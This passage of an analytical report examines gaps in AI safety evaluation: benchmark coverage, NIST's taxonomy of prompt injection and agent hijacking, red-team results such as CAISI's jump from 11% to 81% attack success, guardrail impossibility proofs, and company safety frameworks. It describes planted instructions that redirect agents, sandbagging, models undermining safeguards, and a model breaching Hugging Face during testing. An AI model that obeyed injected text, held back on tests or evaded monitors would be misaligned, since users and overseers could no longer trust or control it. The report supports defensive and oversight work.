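The 88.2% figure for manipulation is misleading, since nearly all of those questions test for false statements or bias. For loss of control, 813 of the 844 questions come from a category called misalignment, and most of those are exam-style questions about ethical theories, so a model can answer them correctly and still disable its own monitoring.

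Some of the shares are doubtful. MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, supplied 115,700 of the questions, but its test has only about 14,000. Most of the rest are practice questions from older tests, which developers don't use for scoring. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, as tests of a tendency to use abilities harmfully. It gave the label for false statements to exactly the same number, which suggests that it applied the labels mechanically. No other benchmark received the harmful-use label, so these questions account for the category's entire average of 12.35%.

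The five zeros are easier to believe but less surprising, because nobody would expect a general-knowledge quiz to show whether a model can copy itself to another server. *Bench-2-CoP* left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio, a biology test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used. Developers and outside evaluators also run specialised tests in which a model acts as an agent. The paper therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a company cannot meet the Code by reporting scores on the best-known public benchmarks.

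In February 2026, seven months after the Code, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) presented *ForesightSafety Bench*, a more specialised benchmark that covers 94 kinds of risk, including self-replication and loss of control. The 22 models they tested generally did well on long-established categories such as hate speech and worse on newer ones such as autonomous action and manipulation. They think this is because developers have had more time to train models against the older dangers, which is plausible, though scores from such different tests are hard to compare. The benchmark shows that a test for a category of risk can be developed within months, but no regulator requires anyone to use this one.

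### Few benchmarks look for new dangers

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how much people already knew about the risks they test. The scheme resembles the four areas ISO 21448 uses for vehicles.

| Kind of risk | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | A fixed set of prompts that ask for harmful content | 170 |
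| Expected but poorly understood | An automated search for new ways to make a model break its rules | 33 |
| Documented in other research but rarely treated as a safety issue | Performance on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Open-ended study of many models interacting | 2 |

The review includes a checklist for benchmark designers and ten recommendations. It recommends that designers look for new risks beyond prepared prompts, for example by having programs rewrite prompts into ever stranger variants, letting language models write new tests, or putting several models together to see whether they copy one another's mistakes. It also suggests a portal where outsiders can submit failures and get credit for finding them, with confirmed failures added to the next version of the benchmark. This would give new failures a regular route into tests, which most of the standards in the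 earlier cases lacked.

A simpler recommendation is to state what a benchmark leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 do so. This would not shorten either delay, but it might stop a buyer from reading a high score as proof of general safety.

Choosing a pass mark is hard even with a good test. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 report mainly the share of answers that pass or fail. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often users make that kind of request. One older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. Hateful requests made up 0.14% of a large sample of real conversations, and sexual ones 5.93%. The estimated exposure is therefore 0.049 × 0.0014, or about 7 in 100,000, for hateful requests and 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 900 in 100,000, for sexual ones. The model failed about three times as often on sexual requests, but the estimated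 exposure was about 130 times as high. (The review gives a much lower figure for sexual content, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The method can't help with a new danger, because nobody yet knows how often it comes up.

The review also warns that test questions can end up in training data. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation could reduce that problem. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, as with the National Security Agency's secret benchmark, but the evaluation would not test for failures outside the selected areas.

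### A benchmark that follows regulation

A benchmark could instead update its own categories. Naphade (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, describes a mostly automated system that adds them from new laws and government guidance. Its predecessor, AIR-BENCH 2024, had 314 detailed categories taken from government rules and company policies. The new version works as follows:

1. A program searches 16 official sources, including the websites of the US Congress, the EU's AI Office, China's internet regulator and NIST.
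2. A language model extracts passages that may describe a risk and translates them into English.
3. A keyword filter keeps passages that mention a concrete harm, such as weapons or fraud, and drops administrative text. A second model checks that the harm is testable, and a person reviews the result.
4. The system splits each passage into separate risks and compares them with the existing categories. It either finds a match or proposes a new category, which a person reviews.
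5. Language models write harmful requests for each category, add a version that appeals to a false authority, and translate them into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

The system added 21 categories from rules published between 2024 and 2026, for a total of 335. The new categories came from 31 passages, including 10 from NIST's Generative AI Profile and six from China's internet regulator. They include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), autonomous cyberattacks and faked media in elections.

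Naphade tested 14 models with 2,680 prompts, two per category in each of four languages. A refusal scored 1, an evasive or partial answer 0.5, and full compliance 0. Average scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For both top-scoring models, a filter in the developer's interface blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Such filters protect users, but the scores don't measure how the models would behave without them. English scores averaged 0.06 lower than on the 2024 prompts. Most models also did slightly worse when the test included the other three languages.

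The system shortens the time between a published rule and a test for it, but it cannot start until a regulator has written about the danger. NIST's profile came out 20 months after ChatGPT, and the benchmark that drew on it came out in 2026, at least 17 months later. Running the system every night since 2022 would have eliminated the second delay without shortening the first.

The keyword filter may add to the delay, because a passage about an unfamiliar danger may contain none of the expected words. The filter would probably discard the Code's general duty to look for other risks, which mentions no concrete harm. The test format is also a limit, because every test checks whether a model refuses a harmful request. A trading agent that sells the same bonds as all the others has received no such request, so adding a new category would not be enough to test for that failure.

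## Prompt injection and the limits of a fixed list of defences

A chatbot that refuses every harmful request from its user can still follow one that a stranger has put in a document it reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any fetched web pages or emails as one stream of text. Nothing in the stream reliably marks which words are instructions and which are material to work on.

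Suppose an employer asks an assistant to summarise a job application, and the application contains a sentence that tells AI assistants to recommend this candidate. A human reader would realise that the applicant wrote the sentence and has no authority over the assistant, but a model may treat it as another instruction and recommend the candidate.

Databases have a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no separate channels for instructions and data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), the first edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, traces many of the security problems of language-model applications to this design.

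In direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instruction, often to get round the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants it in something the model will read, and the user is often the victim. Injection can do more harm when the model is an agent that can send email, run programs or take other actions. Researchers call it agent hijacking when a planted instruction makes an agent carry out the attacker's task. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, separates hijacking from cases in which nobody told the agent to act. Its definition of an "SI control incident" excludes actions that an adversary directed.

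### Why the older categories did not fit

Researchers had studied attacks on machine learning for years before chatbots became popular. When Oprea and Vassilev (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, drafted the taxonomy, a literature search for 2021 and 2022 alone gave them more than 5,000 papers. Much of this work concerned classifiers, which take an input and choose a label for it. The draft started from three main types of attack:

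- **Evasion:** the attacker alters an input so that the model chooses the wrong label, for example so that a car's software reads a stop sign as a speed limit.
- **Poisoning:** the attacker tampers with the training data or the model.
- **Privacy attacks:** the attacker uses the model's answers to work out what was in its training data, or to copy the model.

Prompt injection resembles each type but doesn't fit any of them well. It uses a crafted input against a finished model, as evasion does, but there is no correct label for the model to miss. The model in the job application example may have understood the sentence correctly. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data, which rules out poisoning. An injection can steal private information, but that information may be the user's email rather than anything the model learned in training.

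A committee could still have stretched evasion to cover prompt injection, and the higher levels of the old scheme survived largely intact. The 2024 edition kept three attacker goals, which were to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output or breach someone's privacy, and added a fourth, abuse of the system for purposes its makers prohibit. But it also had to describe a new attacker capability, "resource control", which is the ability to change a document or web page that the model will read later. A tester who thought of attackers as people who tamper with training data or query the model directly had little reason to check what a stranger's web page could do.

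### NIST's taxonomy, edition by edition

In September 2022, people experimenting with OpenAI's GPT-3 showed publicly that text pasted into a prompt could override the developer's instructions. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form of this attack in late February 2023. In one of their later experiments, Microsoft's Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

NIST had begun its taxonomy well before either date. It released a first draft on 30 October 2019 (NIST, 2019), never finished it, and withdrew it on 8 March 2023 in favour of the new draft by Oprea and Vassilev.

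| Version | Date | Treatment of prompt injection and agents |
|---|---|---|
| New draft | 8 March 2023 | Main headings for evasion, poisoning and privacy, none for prompt injection |
| First edition | 4 January 2024 | Separate sections on direct and indirect prompt injection; agents appear in a list of ways to use a model |
| Second edition | 24 March 2025 | An index with a code for each attack; a two-paragraph section on the security of agents |
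| Draft of the third edition, SP 2400-102 | 9 November 2026 | Focus on agents, with a separate index of attacks on them |

The biggest change between the 2023 draft and the first edition was splitting the taxonomy into predictive AI, which covers classifiers and similar systems, and generative AI, which covers chatbots and image generators. Most of the old material went into the predictive half, and prompt injection had a prominent place in the generative half. The first edition also warned that no foolproof defence existed.

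The second edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), made "direct prompting attack" the broad name for anything hostile that a user types. This covers both jailbreaks, which get round a model's refusals, and direct prompt injection. The edition also replaced "abuse" with "misuse". Its index gave prompt injection the code NISTAML.018 and the indirect form NISTAML.015. The indirect form is listed under availability, integrity and privacy, because an attacker can use it to attack any of the three. In a presentation on the edition, Vassilev said the index would help companies build products that check compliance. A scanner could then report that it tests for NISTAML.015, and a buyer could look up what that means.

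In its bulletin announcing the newest draft, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents and defences against them. Comments are open until 18 December 2026.

The recognition delay was about 16 months from the first demonstrations and about 10 months from the appearance of the indirect form, measured to the finished edition because NIST can still change a draft. Both delays are short compared with the earlier cases. Timing helped, as it did when power analysis appeared while NIST was revising FIPS 140. NIST already had a draft under way, and it took comments on the new draft for almost seven months, until 30 September 2023. The procedure also helped, because NIST could add a new half to the taxonomy between the draft and the final text, whereas an ISO committee cannot make technical changes once its final draft has gone out for a vote.

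The separate index of attacks on agents took longer to appear. It came out in draft 44 months after Greshake's paper, partly because few people used agents in early 2023. The general entry for indirect prompt injection had already covered the basic technique since January 2024.

### What NIST's centre has tested

An entry in a taxonomy names and defines an attack, but it doesn't specify how a laboratory should test for it or how many successful attacks are too many. NIST's taxonomy is voluntary and expressly makes no recommendation about acceptable risk. NIST intends it as a common vocabulary for people who write evaluation standards, and it isn't itself an evaluation standard by the definition used here.

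One of the existing tests for prompt injection is AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in June 2024 and which the second edition of the taxonomy mentions. It simulates an agent's work in an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario the agent gets a legitimate task from its user and comes across a planted instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the planted task.

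In January 2025 NIST's CAISI, then still the US AI Safety Institute, published its own experiments with AgentDojo in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Staff tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it was among the best at resisting the known attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They designed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and measured them on others, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to design it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's surroundings.

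If a standard had tested only the known attacks and passed any model on which at most 20% of them succeeded, this model would have passed comfortably. Its certificate would have given little evidence of what a patient attacker could do. Adding a category to the standard would not have helped, because the test would already have included the right class of failure but sampled it badly.

Attacks also succeed more often when they are repeated. Across five planted tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% when the testers tried each attack once to 80% when they tried it 25 times. An attack that works only 5% of the time has a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 independent attempts. A test with one attempt therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can send thousands of emails at almost no cost.

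An average can also hide the worst result. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program and copying a user's largest files for ransom. If attackers could make a model run a malicious program 80% of the time but complete each of the other four tasks only 5% of the time, its average would be 20%, just good enough for the imaginary pass mark. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, which seems plainly right.

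CAISI also added three dangers that AgentDojo had not covered: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out user data in bulk, and writing personalised phishing emails to everyone the user is about to meet. It frequently got the agent to do all three. Staff improved and extended the framework in several days, so new variants take little time to add once there is a working test for a type of failure.

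About a year later the centre helped analyse a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least once. At least one failure per model is weak evidence of poor security, because each model would have faced about 19,000 attempts if they were spread evenly, and one successful hijacking in 19,000 would be a very good record. The differences between models are more informative. Some were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer.

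Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. This gives test writers a reason to collect attacks on the most resistant models available. Gray Swan plans to update its benchmark every quarter through further competitions and to hold back some of the attack data so that developers can't train on all of it. Quarterly updates would mean that new hijacking techniques are missing from the benchmark for only a few months, but they would help less with other kinds of failure.

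| Milestone | Date | After the first demonstrations | After the indirect form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in a finished edition of NIST's taxonomy | January 2024 | 16 months | 10 months |
| AgentDojo released | June 2024 | 21 months | 16 months |
| NIST's centre publishes its own tests | January 2025 | 28 months | 23 months |
| Draft index of attacks on agents | November 2026 | 50 months | 44 months |
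| Test required by NIST, with a pass mark | None by December 2026 | More than 50 months | More than 45 months |

The testing delay therefore continues, although usable tests have existed for most of that time. NIST's centre has built tests and published results, but no NIST document requires anyone to run the tests.

### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2026), the taxonomy's lead author, has since argued that no list of defences can ever be complete. The argument appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. It builds on a result in logic from 1931, when Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin gave a version of this result that uses the length of computer programs, and Vassilev adapts that version to prompts.

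Chaitin's version starts from the fact that some texts have much shorter descriptions than others. A very short program can print a million zeros, but no program much shorter than the string can print a typical string of a million random digits. Almost all long strings are incompressible in this way, but a given proof system can never prove that any particular string beyond a certain length is.

Vassilev considers an organisation with a policy about which prompts its AI system should block. A guardrail is a filter, rule or other mechanism that enforces the policy. He models guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the proof is valid. The argument then goes as follows:

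1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence at the start.
2. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
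3. Suppose the checker could accept a proof of the statement for one of them. Then somebody could write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts, and outputs that prompt.
4. This search program is short. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest has a fixed length. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is one million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
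5. A program of 10,020 bits would then output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

The main theorem is that for any checker, there is a truth about forbidden prompts that it cannot verify, whatever proof it receives. Vassilev concludes that every policy will miss some adversarial prompts. He adds that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find them, so defenders can still make the search harder.

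NIST announced the result on 9 June 2026 as support for its view that organisations should stop treating AI security as something they can finish before release. Vassilev recommends that teams constantly look for new attacks, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and limit the damage when an attack gets through. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

### From the theorem to real guardrails

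The mathematics is sound in the unlimited case, but the theorem alone doesn't establish the conclusion about guardrails. The true statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail doesn't need that length to block the prompt.

A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" covers infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, and there are truths about their program lengths that no checker can verify. Yet a one-line filter can block exactly those prompts. A filter that rejects every prompt would also stop every attack, though it would be useless. So the theorem alone can't show that every guardrail lets something harmful through.

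Real policies are harder to enforce because they depend on meaning. Vassilev's examples show this better than the proof does. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the wording may not reveal which. Attackers can also spread a request over several innocent-looking messages or present it as fiction.

Real systems also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for finite prompts, but part of its proof doesn't work. In one of the two cases he considers, the statement about program length is false, and he counts the checker's failure to verify it as confirmation, even though a checker should reject false statements. With finitely many prompts, a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, and the obstacle is its size. If a model distinguishes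 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

NIST's practical advice to keep updating guardrails is good, but the theorem is not a reason to prefer it to keeping a fixed set, because an updated set is still finite and the theorem applies to it too. The jump from 11% to 81% when testers designed attacks for one particular model is a better argument for continual updates. That experiment also gives some idea of how large the gap was, which no proof of this kind can do. NIST's economic goal requires similar figures, such as how many hours a skilled attacker takes to find a working prompt, and how many more after each update.

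The proof doesn't show that an evaluation standard's list of dangers must be incomplete. A short list can cover an infinite set. For example, the two entries "odd" and "even" cover every whole number. A standard could likewise cover all failures with the entry "any other harm", but that would be hard to test for. The EU's Code of Practice has this problem with its duty to look for further risks. The theorem also concerns a checker that has to verify every truth about the forbidden prompts, whereas a standard samples a system's behaviour and may accept some failures. The March 2023 draft had no heading for prompt injection because it was built around an older kind of system, and no theorem made that omission unavoidable.

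### Where exact enforcement is possible

Two papers from November 2026 define the boundary more carefully. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a guard that examines what a model writes instead of what the user asks. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and lets every permitted one through. The paper assumes that the model could produce any finite text, and proves that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether a text breaks the policy.

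If an algorithm can decide the policy, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard would provide a way to decide the policy, so no exact guard can exist for a policy that no algorithm can decide.

A guard can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but it can't always determine whether a program would ever delete the user's files. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Any program can be modified so that it deletes the files once it has finished, and not before. The modified program deletes the files exactly if the original one stops, so a perfect guard against file deletion could also tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. For a policy like this, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones, and a guard that passes every permitted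 text must also let infinitely many forbidden ones through.

A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them very rarely. If it were wrong only on powers of ten, for example, it would make just seven mistakes on the first million numbers. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error, so a guard could be accurate enough for ordinary use. They recommend writing such policies as a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker. For hijacking, that might be "at most 1% of attacks succeed on these tasks when a skilled attacker has 25 attempts". This is very nearly a required test with a pass mark, which the NIST taxonomy lacks.

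*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper may accept only evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For a rule such as "never open the safe", such evidence can confirm every violation, because anyone can run the program and record the step at which the safe opens. But no system of checkable evidence can confirm the safety of every safe program.

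One example program in the paper searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and as of November 2026 nobody had proved or disproved it. In tests of up to a million steps, the program never opened the safe. Other rules are even harder to check. If a program must eventually answer every customer, a finite record can't always confirm a failure, because a customer who has waited a year may get an answer tomorrow.

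A time limit makes all these questions decidable, but a checker that is always right must sometimes run for nearly the whole limit. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction comes from programs designed to cause trouble, not typical ones. This is reassuring about accidents but much less so about attacks, because attackers choose difficult cases on purpose.

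The gatekeeper can still be useful if it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program. For example, the gatekeeper could admit only programs written in a restricted language with no command for opening the safe. It would then refuse many harmless programs, but it would never admit one that opens the safe.

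Amer and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion through a different argument. A monitor that sees each action before it happens, and can stop it, can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of harmful actions. It doesn't have to predict what a program will eventually do, because it can wait until the program tries a banned action. They therefore prefer to control an agent's actions at the system's boundary rather than judge in advance the text that requests them.

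This suits prompt injection particularly well, because the monitor doesn't have to recognise the attack. Suppose an email assistant can send messages only to addresses its user has approved. A planted instruction cannot make it forward the inbox to a stranger, whatever its wording. The second edition of NIST's taxonomy similarly advises designers to assume injections may succeed, and to limit what a model with access to untrusted text can do. But the hijacked assistant could still send a false message to an approved colleague, because the rule covers only addresses. Somebody has to think of that danger too and add a rule for it, so a list of forbidden actions also needs regular revision.

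## Which dangers AI companies' safety frameworks list

Each AI company chooses the dangers, tests and responses in its own safety framework and can revise its list of dangers at any time, so these frameworks show how such a list develops without a committee or a vote. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. By December 2025, METR, which had proposed the idea, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twenty companies had promised to write one.

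### From a listed danger to a decision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example. For each danger it tracks, the company writes a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff then work out what abilities a model would need to raise the risk meaningfully, and these become capability thresholds.

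Each danger has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". For cyberattacks, a model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that limit hackers today, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

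OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets a score for each in advance as a warning sign. Staff run them on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker may find a way round the refusals. A committee of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results. It can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies by outside experts, or decide that the model has crossed a threshold. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

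The committee only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. No outside laboratory has to agree, as one must for a security certificate.

### What twelve companies list

METR's comparison includes the dangers that each framework covered in December 2025. The table groups the most common ones.

| Danger | Companies that list it |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | All except Cohere |
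| Cyberattacks | All except Naver |
| Automated AI research | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation or persuasion | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Unlawful discrimination | Cohere, NVIDIA |

The companies' agreement on weapons and hacking is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read one another's work. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its criteria for choosing dangers, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. None of the twelve lists includes prompt injection or sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Most of the companies reserve their lists for catastrophes, so they probably left out some everyday failures on purpose.

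The frameworks also differ in how much they commit a company to do. All twelve describe safeguards for release and a way to update the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Without that last commitment, a company could test a dangerous model superficially and truthfully report a low score.

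### How three of the lists changed

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all revised their frameworks. The table shows notable changes, including changes to what the companies promised to do about the dangers.

| Date | Framework | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1 | First list: catastrophic misuse, and models that can act or copy themselves without help | First version |
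| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | First list: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; model autonomy | The fewest warning signs that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1 | First list: autonomy, biosecurity, cyberattacks, AI research | The main foreseeable paths to severe harm |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2 | Added automated AI research; downgraded self-copying to a checkpoint | Reaching the checkpoint should prompt more tests before stronger safeguards |
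| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | Added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's | A model might deliberately undermine human control |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Dropped persuasion; downgraded nuclear and radiological threats and most of model autonomy; gave AI self-improvement its own category | New criteria for what belongs on the list |
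| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3 | Added harmful manipulation | Models could change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | Dropped its promise to pause alone if safeguards were not ready | A lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, separate framework for regulators | Listed manipulation and loss of control | EU and Californian law |

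AI companies have treated the danger of persuasion differently. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) wrote that a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own in September 2025. Anthropic recognised the danger in its March 2025 framework but thought it "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

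OpenAI said it removed persuasion because it did not meet the company's new definition of severe harm, and because many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to deal with persuasion by other means, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. This is a reasonable way to handle propaganda, which is easier to spot in use than in a laboratory. But OpenAI did not argue that its 2023 fears had been mistaken. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society had to respond to many aspects of persuasion but denied that this let OpenAI "off the hook". He had also asked OpenAI's o3 model, whose answer included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a subject for research.

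Others welcomed the revision. Fortune (2025) reported praise for its clearer categories and its greater emphasis on models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

### Only measurable dangers qualify

The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework set five criteria for the dangers the company would track fully. The route to harm must be plausible, tests must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools available in about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

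Requiring a test makes practical sense, because without a way to measure a threshold, nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But the requirement can keep a new kind of failure off the main list, even if the danger is plausible and severe, until researchers work out how to measure it.

OpenAI created "research categories" for dangers in this position. There are five:

- **Long-range autonomy:** the model carries out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.
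- **Sandbagging:** it performs differently in tests than in real use, so that the tests mislead.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** it survives, copies itself and gathers resources on its own.
- **Undermining safeguards:** it deceives its overseers or sabotages the controls on it.
- **Nuclear and radiological:** it helps someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon.

OpenAI committed to developing threat models and measurements for its research categories, and to publishing summaries where feasible. Some of these categories already affect decisions. For example, if a model is High in any tracked category and testers find that it can undermine safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards must withstand that ability. But research categories have no High or Critical thresholds, so they can't trigger a halt as tracked categories can.

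The nuclear category was on OpenAI's main list in 2023. OpenAI moved it off the main list because staff cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, and because a bomb-maker would also need material and equipment that are very hard to get. The list therefore can't be read as a ranking of dangers.

A model can also make measurement unreliable by sandbagging, which is holding back when it can tell that it is being tested. A low score means little if the model can do this. OpenAI's approach is to find a way to draw out the hidden ability or else assume a cautious upper limit. This is sound as long as testers realise that the model is holding back.

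OpenAI listed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the EU's Code of Practice and a California law. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and has tables with tiers of increasing capability for all but manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor for abuse after release. The EU Code requires measurable tiers for each risk a company identifies, so this entry looks incomplete, although the document is only the public summary of what OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office.

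OpenAI now has a second framework alongside its Preparedness Framework, with a lower threshold for harm. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A danger that could kill 500 people would be severe enough for the second framework but not for the Preparedness Framework.

### Fast changes in both directions

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its rules within 11 days, less time than an ISO committee needs for its shortest ballot. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The same day, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. By 18 August it had paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run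 on hold and published stricter rules for research.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring, in which detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

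OpenAI had reason to hurry because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. This is a general weakness of capability thresholds, because the safeguards depend on an estimate of the model's ability and are too weak if that estimate is too low.

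OpenAI's written framework changed more slowly than its practice. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, and on 18 August 2026 it was still promising to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed the model at the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that threshold.

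Companies can loosen commitments just as easily. Anthropic's first policy included a promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training. The March 2025 version still committed the company to pausing if its safeguards were not ready, but Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that it no longer included the promise to prepare for a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful company paused, careless ones could take the lead in AI development, and this argument has some force. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023, and the commitment was valuable mainly because it would bind the company even when keeping it hurt its business.

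In its first framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for particular kinds of misuse. The second framework suggests such fine-tuning mainly where outsiders could do it themselves, for instance because OpenAI plans to release the model's weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though Fortune also quotes him as saying he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

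OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the competitor. The condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as other companies' safeguards weaken. Suppose two companies each block 99% of dangerous requests and a third releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. Either of the first two could argue that lowering its own rate to 90% would add little risk, since anyone it refused could use the third company's model.

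A safety framework depends on the staff who carry it out as well as on its text. OpenAI's first framework gave the day-to-day work to a Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report.

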